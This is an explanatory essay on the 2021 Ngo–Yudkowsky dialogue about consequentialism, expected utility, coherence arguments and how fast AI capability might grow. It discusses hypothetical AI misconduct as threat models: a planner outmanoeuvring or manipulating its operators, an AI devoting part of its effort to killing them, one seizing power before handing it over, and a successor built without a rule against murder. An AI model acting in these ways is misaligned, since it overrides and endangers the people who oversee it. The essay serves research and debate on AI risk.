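# The second Ngo–Yudkowsky dialogue of 2021, on consequentialism, coherence and AI capability gains

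## The conversation and the ideas it assumes

On 14 September 2021 two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, spent about four hours arguing by text message about how very capable AI would behave and what the world would look like as it arrived. The log appeared that November as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*. Yudkowsky held that any AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future would by default push the world towards particular outcomes, and he doubted that people would get many years of very useful AI before lethal AI arrived. Ngo thought he was too confident about both. This was their third session that month, and they took for granted much of the first two, as well as a debate Yudkowsky had in 2008.

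Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, largely by him. The participant list of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* describes Ngo as "now at OpenAI", the company behind GPT-3, the language model that both men repeatedly used as an example. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated. He called the breaks, offered paraphrases when the two talked past each other, and once cautioned Yudkowsky about ad hominem. Yudkowsky was trying to convey a worked-out position, while Ngo said that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models rather than make specific claims of his own. As a result, Yudkowsky's view appears in the log much more fully than Ngo's.

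The two men wrote to each other on Discord, a chat service, in channels that MIRI had set up for the purpose. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the whole series, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. The light editing fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks and links, and moved some messages so that replies follow what they answer. MIRI calls the result "deliberately highly unedited and raw". MIRI put the 14 September log on its blog on 18 November 2021, three days after the earlier sessions had gone up on the discussion site LessWrong, according to the archive at GreaterWrong (2021). Before publication, some participants added dated comments to the log. In two of these, from 14 November, Yudkowsky revised how strongly he had stated particular forecasts.

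In the first of the session's four parts, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had once relied too heavily on the idea of recursive self-improvement and was now relying too heavily on consequentialism. They then discussed expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and whether a human motive such as honour fits that scheme. After a break, Ngo asked what the theory had ever predicted in advance, and they argued over how much confidence anyone may place in a theory without such predictions. Soares remarked that they seemed to be going in a circle. The last part covered whether governments would prepare for advanced AI and whether AI would visibly raise economic output before it became dangerous. It ended with Ngo asking for a reply to the researcher Paul Christiano's case for a gradual transition.

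### AGI, self-improvement and the 2008 debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that humans can. An AGI could learn protein chemistry, then contract law, then bookkeeping, as a capable person might. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is not AGI, because it predicts the shapes of proteins very well but does nothing else.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI, with each gain making the next one easier. Suppose a system takes a year to design a successor that does the same research twice as fast. If later improvements are no harder to find, the next one takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole series takes less than two years, however many generations follow. But research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If every improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubled speed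 cancels the extra work and each generation takes a year. If it takes three times as much, progress slows down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* builds a more careful economic model of these opposing effects. Yudkowsky calls very fast RSI "FOOM", which Häggström (2013) describes as taking perhaps weeks or even hours.

The word comes from an argument that Yudkowsky had in late 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to MIRI's page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, they argued about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought they would, through RSI. Hanson disagreed, and an economist at Econlib who sided with him expected any superintelligence to come in a "gradual and decentralized manner", with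 no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first. By Yudkowsky's later account, Hanson also expected that developers would have to train AI separately for many domains, with little transfer between them. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two met again for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. MIRI collected the exchange as a book in 2013. In 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had always meant RSI as a way for an AI that was already general to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human level.

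### Consequentialism

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean a way of choosing actions, not the ethical view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. A consequentialist in his sense considers possible actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose result scores best. His example in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, the log of the first two sessions, is a cat hunting a mouse. The mouse may run left or right, and the cat's movements will differ each time, but the hunt tends to end the same way. When varied starting points keep leading to one result, Yudkowsky infers that something inside the system is searching for actions that produce it. The search need not be conscious, or even happen in one place. On his account, much of a cat's skill comes from small adjustments to its brain after past failures, and someone who inspected the neurons one at a time could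 miss it. Humans have this sort of skill too, and also plan deliberately.

Ngo wanted to separate the skill of planning from its use. He imagined a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes down a plan for getting from one to the other. Such a system reasons about consequences, he said, but it isn't pursuing any goal of its own. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he pointed out that if someone fed it the real world as its "hypothetical", it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change. He thought the danger came from the planning itself, because a plan strong enough to force a hard outcome on a complicated world has to deal with obstacles, including people who might interfere. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about whether the training methods developers actually use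 would produce Ngo's detached planner or a system that also pursues goals of its own, which is a factual question.

Yudkowsky answered this with an analogy. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks share almost everything. Likewise, he argued, an AI that learns to solve hard scientific problems will by default have learned most of what it needs to outmanoeuvre people. Human brains turned out to be able to build nuclear reactors, even though natural selection never rewarded anyone for doing so. The analogy depends on the disputed assumption that designing molecular machines and manipulating humans overlap as much as driving cars of different colours. Yudkowsky himself asked whether an AI could be superhuman at the first and not at the second, and his rough answer was "Perhaps, but not by default".

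### Pivotal acts

How much any of this matters depends on how powerful an AI people would need. Yudkowsky addressed this with the idea of a pivotal act, an action made possible by AI that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. After that, too many would have code that could destroy the world if someone ran it at greater scale. One of the early groups would therefore have to use its AGI to end the danger. His usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He used it to illustrate the level of power he thought necessary, not as a proposal. He said he had another act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely but equally unacceptable in present politics.

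Ngo suggested milder candidates. An AI might make a breakthrough in alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fear of cheating, or produce evidence of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders slow things down. Yudkowsky thought that alignment research would be even more dangerous work for an AI than nanotechnology, because it would involve tasks such as writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. He judged effective monitoring politically unachievable, and persuasion on that scale seemed to him to amount to superhuman manipulation, about the worst skill to try to make safe. His view of monitoring is a judgement about governments and has little to do with how minds work. Ngo, who felt less expert on geopolitics and less free to discuss it in public,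 did not dispute it. He did object that the whole framing "builds in doom by default". The objection is fair, because anyone who thinks that several modest measures could together achieve safety will not accept that a single overwhelming act is needed.

### What the first dialogue left open

MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) describes the sessions of 5 and 8 September as a discussion of how easy it is to avoid consequentialism in powerful AGI systems. Yudkowsky held that any AI able to save the world would steer towards outcomes strongly enough to be dangerous, unless someone did difficult work to prevent it. Ngo doubted this, arguing that people seek power largely because their ancestors had to survive and compete in groups, whereas a neural network trained on mathematics or text has no such history. GPT-3, he noted, could reason a little but showed hardly any drive to do anything.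 He thought that AI might become far better than humans at science, including alignment research, before it was good at taking over. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's abilities to a vast store of shallow memorized patterns, and suspected that adding more layers to such models would not by itself produce AGI. He granted that a superhuman theorem-prover might be possible without the dangerous kind of cognition, and said he would switch to building one at once if a proof could save the world, but he knew of no such proof. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people around it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designed nanomachines and gave 1% of its thought to killing its operators would be lethal. Neither could point to an existing AI as powerful as those they were discussing, so Yudkowsky extrapolated from humans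 and evolution, and Ngo from the language models of the day.

### Yudkowsky's request to his readers

In a preface dated 6 November 2021, Yudkowsky asked people not to summarize the dialogue by announcing his "main" idea or "the key point". He preferred "Eliezer replied that" to "Eliezer's main reply is", because the second phrase requires a guess, often a wrong one, about what he thinks matters most. He explained that what he talks about depends on where the other person is stuck. Years earlier he had spent his time arguing that superintelligence was possible at all, but by 2021 people accepted that and were stuck on other points. He had already been correcting Ngo's notes for the same reason, changing "the core concept" to "a concept". Where Ngo had him saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", he also asked for wording about the current trajectory, because he was describing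 where present efforts led, not an inevitable result.

The request bears on Ngo's opening argument of 14 September. In *3rd discussion*, his own summary of the session, which Yudkowsky had not checked, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky had made the same mistake with RSI and with consequentialism. Each time he had taken one powerful abstraction, made too little allowance for how messy such things become in the real world, and so predicted a leap with hardly any time beforehand to learn and prepare. Yudkowsky replied in part that Ngo was mistaking the point where an opponent had got stuck for the centre of Yudkowsky's own views. He had given the same explanation on 8 September, when Ngo remarked that he seemed to have been trying to share two core intuitions for a long time. He said then that he had dwelt on RSI because Hanson doubted that AI could advance quickly, and on consequentialism because later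 critics could not see why alignment was hard. That is a reasonable account of why he wrote so much about each, but it leaves most of Ngo's complaint unanswered. The complaint was about whether the ideas forecast the course of AI correctly, and Yudkowsky agreed that great gains had come first by a route other than RSI.

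## Whether expected utility theory describes powerful AI

### What the success of deep learning implies

In the dialogue, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had put too much trust in recursive self-improvement (RSI) and was now doing the same with consequentialism. His evidence was the success of deep learning. The large gains after 2008 came as human researchers trained neural networks with far more computing power, before RSI had begun to matter. Both men thought a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but Ngo doubted that they could infer much from this about the years leading up to one.

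Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He cited what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, the idea that people imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem but usually fail at some boring point before it. For example, a company worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then collapses because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app, though its ideas about serving those users may have been good. In the same way, Yudkowsky said, he had attacked Hanson's case against rapid progress with the most powerful argument he had, and missed that the case could fail sooner for a duller reason, which was that using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem turned out to work. He said his argument was correct but about the wrong subject, which he considered very different from being wrong about the right subject.

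The distinction between an incorrect argument and a correct argument about the wrong subject seemed mainly semantic to Ngo. He argued that anyone who uses an idea to forecast events also assumes that nothing else will invalidate the idea or make it much less relevant. Once that unstated premise is included, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect one. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that forecasters should learn to state such premises explicitly.

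That concession matters, but it leaves part of Yudkowsky's position intact. He claimed that a sufficiently smart AI would improve itself very quickly if people lost control of it, and deep learning has not tested that claim. Ngo was attacking the forecast, which depends on both the conditional claim and the premise that nothing else intervenes. He argued that the step from consequentialism to extinction depends on the same kind of premise, and that the possibility of another surprise in AI should make people less sure of it, even if they can't say what the surprise will be.

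Yudkowsky thought another surprise before AGI was likely enough to take seriously. But he compared expecting it to remove this particular danger with hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. He already allowed for "miracles", his word for favourable developments that his model did not predict, and put the chance that one would save humanity below 10%. Much of that pessimism came from his view that people were too unprepared to take advantage of a miracle.

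Yudkowsky was right that an unknown surprise might not be helpful. Deep learning brought faster progress than Hanson's arguments suggested, which was bad news for anyone hoping for more time. But Ngo was arguing for less confidence, and the possibility of a surprise in either direction supports that. Yudkowsky granted that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in similar ways. Still, the analogy rests on a single past case and gives no reason to doubt consequentialism in particular. Any such reason would have to come from examining the theory behind it.

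### Expected utility and money pumps

Yudkowsky treated "consequentialism" as a simpler way of talking about expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Here p(o|a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and u(o) is how much the agent values *o*, expressed as a number. An action with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 7, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will prefer it to a certain outcome worth 6.

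The usual argument that an AI should choose like this begins with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s. The theorem applies to an agent that can compare any two gambles and whose preferences never run in a circle. A small enough change in probabilities must never reverse a strict preference, and mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must never change which one the agent prefers. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

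According to coherence arguments, an agent is also worse off for breaking the conditions. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A and collects $1, then B for C and collects another, then A for B and collects a third. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Inconsistent beliefs can cost money too. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely, and no rain also 60% likely, will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1.

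Ngo asked what a human's utility function assigns values to. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo would need homework to acquire the concept: take an agent whose choices seem to violate expected utility, find a way to pump money out of it, and do this a few dozen times. People may well come to find the theory compelling this way, but the reply doesn't answer the question. The answer matters because the agent loses from the trader's scheme only if holding A after three swaps counts as the same outcome as holding A at the start.

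### Honour, and humans far from the savanna

Ngo then raised the case of an agent whose concept of honour makes it turn down money. Yudkowsky saw two possibilities. Honour might help the agent reach some outcome, as when a merchant who never cheats earns more over a lifetime because people trust him. Otherwise, optimization for other outcomes would not have produced honour.

Ngo pointed out that people often don't experience such concepts as means to anything. Someone may refuse to kill simply because killing feels wrong, even though evolution, which optimizes for reproduction, presumably gave people that instinct. Yudkowsky answered that this showed that humans are poor at noticing their own consequentialist structure, not that they depart from it. He also doubted that an instinct against killing is universal. When Yudkowsky said "you" could see what honour was for, he meant an outside observer,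 but Ngo thought he meant the agent, and it took them some minutes to notice the misunderstanding.

Yudkowsky's two possibilities cover nearly every case, so an example of honour alone can hardly refute him. Honour is consequentialist if it helps an agent get better outcomes, and otherwise something other than optimization for outcomes produced it. The second possibility also allows for an AI whose developers train it directly to behave honourably, instead of hoping that honour will emerge from training on results. The example doesn't show whether such training would still work in a very capable system.

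Ngo said that evolution had shaped human consequentialism for an earlier environment. He thought people remain consequentialist in a new environment only because they can reflect on what they are doing or because it strongly resembles the old one. Yudkowsky replied that this was false. He said that the brain is large, but the pattern that makes its behaviour coherent is simple, and simple patterns carry over to situations that are only weakly similar. He said this has nothing to do with reflection, since a person can count sheep correctly without knowing why two and two make four.

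Yudkowsky's best evidence was the Apollo programme. Natural selection trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they also went to the Moon. Like the nuclear reactors he had mentioned in an earlier session, this shows that the human ability to plan works far outside the conditions that produced it. It is less clear that this ability brings a single-minded pursuit of outcomes with it. Lukas Gloor, commenting under the log, noted that some humans are open to correction by others and not especially focused on explicit goals of their own. He wondered whether an AI trained to be helpful would really be driven more by its own goals than by the wish to help. Ngo replied that he considered one of Yudkowsky's weakest arguments to be his use of the gap between von Neumann and a village idiot to explain why the next step beyond humans would be much more consequentialist than most people.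 Ngo regretted not having pressed him on it. Von Neumann was a far better mathematician than most people, but it doesn't follow that he pursued outcomes more relentlessly.

### What the theory has predicted

Ngo asked for successful predictions made by expected utility theory and suggested looking in economics. Yudkowsky thought this far too narrow and offered the Apollo program as deeper evidence, but Ngo wanted predictions, and people already knew about Apollo.

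Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions seem too obvious to impress anyone. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic, Simplicio, objects that everyone already knew people enjoy orgasms, so this is no advance prediction. Yudkowsky argued that the fact needn't have been obvious. Organisms might have wanted things associated with rolling down hills, and only the evolutionary account explains why they don't. Expected utility likewise implies that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine these preferences and probabilities when they choose. It also implies that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them making it.

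Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he worried that people badly overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and he thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Evolutionary psychology was a good example for his side too, since many people have misapplied it and it is hard to tell who has without making them predict something new. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major data points on general optimization processes, natural selection and humans, and that people who declined to reason from them would end up relying on unstated theories of their own. The shortage of data made Ngo more concerned, because he thought a theory meant to describe intelligent agency should have led to new insights about the two cases people could examine.

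Yudkowsky made one forecast about AI. He expected that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems would tend to assign weights to features of outcomes and to possible paths through time. By default, it would roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources among conflicting plans, as in the formula above. The forecast is testable, but showing that a network prefers likely routes to success over unlikely ones would prove little, because any competent problem-solver must do that. A harder test is whether the weights a network assigns to outcomes and paths stay consistent across unrelated tasks, which researchers have since tried to measure in language models. In 2021 the forecast did not meet Ngo's request for a success already on record.

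They also disagreed about what would count as a novel prediction. Ngo said that probability theory had produced some, and cited the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He considered this an easy claim to make, and irrelevant to whether such calculations appear inside an AGI. Ngo thought it better than nothing. One reader suggested counting reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, including the programs with which DeepMind mastered Atari games. But engineers wrote those programs to maximize expected reward, so their success shows that expected utility is a useful design principle. It is much weaker evidence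 that expected utility will emerge where nobody designed it in.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came closer to what Ngo wanted by making a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, since its surroundings may be rich in either. Running both reactions at once wastes energy, so the bacterium should suppress one. Wentworth generalized this to the whole metabolism. He predicted that, at any moment, one should be able to assign a value to every substance, including the molecules that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 3, and the energy for either conversion is worth 1. Turning B into A uses ingredients worth 4 to make a product worth 5, so the cell may allow it, but turning A into B uses ingredients worth 6 to make a product worth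 3, so the cell should suppress it. To bring in probability, Wentworth added that the value of stored fat should be a weighted average of its value in the different environments the organism may soon face.

Wentworth knew of no experimental results either way. He said it would count heavily against the theory if biologists found an exception and could not explain it by some overlooked function. Ngo called this a very useful example of an advance prediction. Even if the prediction held, it would lend limited support to Yudkowsky's view of AI, because Wentworth distinguished coherent utilities from consequentialism, and a bacterium can use its resources efficiently without planning.

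### How confident Yudkowsky was entitled to be

Yudkowsky denied that he was ignoring the lack of advance predictions. If the subject were thermodynamics, he said, he would tell people that they can't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. Since the subject wasn't thermodynamics, he lowered his confidence and carried on, like someone lost in a forest guessing which way is north. Ngo replied that he thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of a theory implying that they were lost mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky suspected Ngo of demanding predictions selectively. Near the end of the session, he asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from Christiano's essay on gradual progress, much of which, he said, explained why its theories needn't fit even the known history of human evolution.

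The argument continued in public comments, which Bensinger later excerpted in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newtonian gravity as the same kind of theory. Newton's theory is a claim about the physical world, and people came to trust it because of successes such as the prediction of Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, a tool for organizing what one knows. In his view, the sensible question for Newton was how he knew that the planets moved as his particular equations described, not whether calculus was impressive enough to describe them. The corresponding question for AI is how anyone knows that real systems will come close to the abstraction of expected utility.

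Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He didn't have it in his head as Yudkowsky did, so hearing Yudkowsky say that something followed from consequentialism was much like hearing the financier George Soros say that something followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets. Such ideas may contain real insight and still be too vague to predict anything. In another comment Ngo compared being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI to being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, given that money does flow. He used advance predictions to tell precise concepts from evocative metaphors.

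The commenter dxu defended Yudkowsky with an example from physics. Once people understand that the conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in physical law, they can no longer imagine an otherwise identical universe where energy isn't conserved. In dxu's view, a critic can shake their confidence only by finding a flaw in the derivation or its assumptions, not by giving general warnings about human bias. Ngo replied that this misplaces the burden of proof, because by the same standard one would have to accept deep theories linking AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic until somebody refuted each in detail.

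Yudkowsky was right that a piece of mathematics does not need to be confirmed by a successful prediction, as Newtonian gravity was by the discovery of Neptune. But the claim that training will produce agents that fit the mathematics is empirical, and he supported it with two familiar cases and no confirmed prediction. This evidence justifies taking the danger seriously. It is weak support for putting the chance of rescue by a development his model does not predict at less than 10%, even allowing for his doubts about human preparedness.

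### Whether any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Another objection predates the dialogue and concerns the question about utility functions that Yudkowsky had answered by assigning homework. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah accepted that an agent which departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. But he denied that conforming to the theory makes an agent pursue goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of the universe in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be constructed for anything an agent does, so, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the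 behavior of advanced AI?* puts it, coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

Ngo had examined this argument in a 2019 blog post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He used Yudkowsky's example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller cares only about which city they are in, they have wasted $150. If they care about whole histories, they may like travelling in a circle. The same explanation could apply to the agent in the money pump, which may enjoy swapping and consider $3 a fair price.

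Travelling in a circle would count as waste if utility had to attach to the state of the world at a single moment. Ngo objected that no coherence theorem requires this, and that it would rule out sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment need not contain enough information to show whether she has succeeded. The restriction also doesn't fully work, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with new memories. To call the trip incoherent, an observer has to decide that those differences don't matter, and the theorems don't determine which differences matter. Ngo recommended giving up formal coherence as a way to predict real behaviour and talking instead about how goal-directed a system is, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later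 added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad argument.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. The most promising replies look for that connection in the forces that shape an agent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes several such forces: an agent has reason to reform preferences that leave it worse off, designers and selection processes that reward success will favour coherent agents, and coherent agents have an advantage in competition. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates selection with a population of replicators that have random reflexes. Some keep turning one situation into another and back again, and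 they tend to lose out to replicators that don't waste effort this way. Training could work similarly. If developers reward an AI for finished work, they will tend to weed out versions that go in circles, even if that behaviour maximises some strange utility function.

This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The claim that powerful AI will pursue outcomes now depends on developers rewarding outcomes, and on that training instilling a concern for outcomes that persists in new situations. The coherence theorems don't show that either condition holds. They only give a reason to expect that an AI that already cares about outcomes will pursue them without obvious waste. Selection removes only the waste that training penalizes, so an AI could remain inconsistent in areas its training didn't cover.

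It is unclear how much of this Yudkowsky would dispute. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect superintelligent AI, as a strong default, to care only about the distant future. Commenters called this a misreading. One pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay on coherence lets an agent prefer some apples to others and generally makes clear what the agent in each example wants. Another said that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover whole histories of the world. Byrnes was not persuaded, though he added a caveat to his essay. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly whether utility maximization by itself rules anything out, but that he had not applied the answer to the rest of his thinking about AI risk. If the commenters are right, Yudkowsky did not make this technical error, but expected utility theory then rules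 out very little until someone specifies what the AI values.

The discussion also produced an argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion that doesn't depend on the theorems. An AI with a rule against personally committing murder might build a successor without the rule, since the successor's killings would not be its own, but an AI that wants more humans to be alive has good reason to pass that preference on. Concern for outcomes might therefore survive redesign better than personal rules do. Byrnes answered that an AI could also want the world to *keep* some property at all times, such as a certain person being in control. An AI that only wanted the person to end up in control might lock them somewhere safe, gather power, and hand it over later, whereas one that wanted them in control throughout could not. An AI can pass this kind of preference to its successors too, and the preference gives it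 much less reason to seize power along the way.

Shah did not take his objection as proof that powerful AI would be safe. In emails, he expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with a very large impact require it, and that developers will end up building systems that produce such plans. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he thought such reasoning was dangerous only when it served a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that AI would acquire good enough goals without much special effort.

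## Whether useful AI comes long before dangerous AI

Even if Yudkowsky was right about how very powerful AI would behave, people might first have many years with AI that could change the world but not take it over. Near the end of the session, Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this intermediate period. He understood Yudkowsky to think that there was no "half-capable" window between systems that memorize shallow patterns, like GPT-3, and systems that single-mindedly pursue outcomes, or at least that humanity would not pass through it slowly.

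Soares thought, less confidently, that much of Ngo's hope lay in that window. Early in it, researchers could learn how to align AI in practice, and later, AI that still lacked the dangerous focus might be capable enough to save the world. Ngo had also asked Yudkowsky how governments would behave in a world that had gone through a century's worth of change in a decade and grown ten times richer. Soares added "a couple of warning shots", meaning failures alarming enough to make governments act. As Soares described Yudkowsky's view, the politics of AGI would happen "the day after tomorrow", with chatbots that talk like people instead of warning shots.

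Yudkowsky's comments leave it unclear how firmly he rejected the intermediate period. At first he said he didn't feel confident about whether people would spend long with AI that could dramatically raise world output. When Soares described the half-capable window, he replied "that's... allowed?" and said he would have no right to yell at reality if it happened. On 14 November he added a comment to the first answer, saying that his confidence "seems understated". He would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which people had systems that could dramatically increase world GDP and were actually using them to do so. He thought no single principle ruled this out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently from what he expected.

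So he thought the period possible but unlikely. His comment is about use as well as ability, so five years of very capable AI that hardly anyone deployed would not contradict it. He had also conceded elsewhere that the success of deep learning made some sort of pause more plausible. If AI could reach human level without recursive self-improvement, people might spend a while with AGI before any very fast self-improvement began, though he wasn't sure this would help.

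### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

Yudkowsky's main argument for a short gap between useful and dangerous AI was his earlier example of human brains and nuclear reactors. Building a reactor requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and evolution never trained any animal in these separately. Yudkowsky inferred that there is a core of general reasoning that brings many abilities at once. He also thought a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to add this core, because natural selection had added few genes since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If AI developers find a similar core, their systems could go from being useful at a few tasks to being good at almost everything, without a long period in between.

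Ngo gave a different explanation in a document dated 25 September, which set out his own views after weeks of questioning Yudkowsky's. He doubted that the underlying method of thinking had changed in any major way between chimpanzees and humans, because their brains are so alike and the species separated so recently. He listed three differences that might be enough to explain why humans are so much more capable. Humans have brains three or four times as large, they grow up in a rich culture, and they have various small adaptations that help them learn from it, such as infants' attention to language and readiness to mimic.

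Culture can produce a sudden change because how much a group knows depends heavily on how accurately its members copy one another. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on 80% of what it knows. The stock of knowledge will level off at 50 techniques, when each generation forgets as many as it invents. If the same people pass on 99%, it will level off at 1,000. This modest improvement in copying makes the group twenty times more knowledgeable, though nobody has become better at inventing. Ngo argued that chimpanzees never had a culture that accumulated in this way, so natural selection did little to direct their intelligence towards technology. Developers train AI on human language and writing from the beginning, so he did not expect later systems to gain much from a similar change in culture.

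Ngo concluded that chimpanzees with human-like adaptations for learning, raised in a human culture, could work as manual labourers and perhaps operate machinery. He found the evidence from real chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain. He also claimed that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be superhuman at research if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Yudkowsky had trouble picturing this, and said in a later conversation that it didn't seem like something that should happen in the normal course of events.

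Others questioned how far Ngo's explanation carries over to AI. Ngo expected that acting in the world would be about as hard for an AI trained only to answer questions as science is for chimpanzees. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who commented on his draft, thought it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it are much more alike than this comparison suggests. Carl Shulman, another researcher, pointed out that things other than culture can also turn a small improvement into a large one. An AI that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps gets through a hundred-step argument without error about 37% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Shulman thought that such gains could matter a great deal in programming, engineering, management and persuasion.

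Yudkowsky himself replied that AI has advantages that human evolution lacked, since developers can run more and more of it, while brains can't be enlarged at will or joined together. He also thought it a mistake to treat culture as a peculiarity of human history and then assume that AI's development would be simple. He said people should guess that it will have some strange thresholds too. Ngo answered that humans will do whatever an AI can't yet do, which should smooth out its effects. Humans had no such help, he said, and would have developed more gradually if another species had been able to teach them culture. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen, but took it as a reason to expect little economic change before AGI. He expected businesses to add one thing that AI does well to work that humans mostly did, and their owners to take the profits and stop there.

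Ngo's account weakens the argument from chimpanzees, because it explains the same facts without assuming that a core of general reasoning suddenly appeared. But Shulman's point about errors is a separate reason to expect a jump, and it applies to AI whichever account of human evolution is correct.

### Memorizing patterns and understanding them

The two men also disagreed about what GPT-3 showed. Yudkowsky called it a shallow pattern-memorizer, and Ngo answered that there is a continuous spectrum between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. A network can store the answers to a few hundred sums, but there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and at some point learning how to add takes less room than storing the answers. Ngo thought the same was true of language models and everything people write about. To memorize more patterns, they have to work at a higher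 level of abstraction and infer some parts of a pattern from others, so they gradually build a model of the world. If he was right, AI should pass through every stage between GPT-3 and a human scientist. He admitted that his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's before he saw the GPT models.

Yudkowsky agreed that memorizing more patterns requires some understanding. He doubted that models built like GPT-3 could keep learning deeper patterns until they matched humans, since earlier kinds of network had failed to learn patterns that GPT-3 could. When Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence against his view, Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's and said Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction". Ngo had been asking for that sort of success from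 expected utility theory. Yudkowsky did not think it was enough to establish that GPT-3's design would reach human performance if scaled from 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 300 trillion.

Ngo then looked for a test on which they would disagree. He argued that AI would become better at scientific research than the least able humans before it was fully general. Since those humans have general intelligence too, he thought it would be odd if narrow AI stalled in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would stall below even the least able humans. Ngo suggested giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had learned from a completely different kind of material. Even a successor that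 could hold its own against an economics professor would not impress him if it was repeating points it had read. Ngo remarked that this made such a test harder to find.

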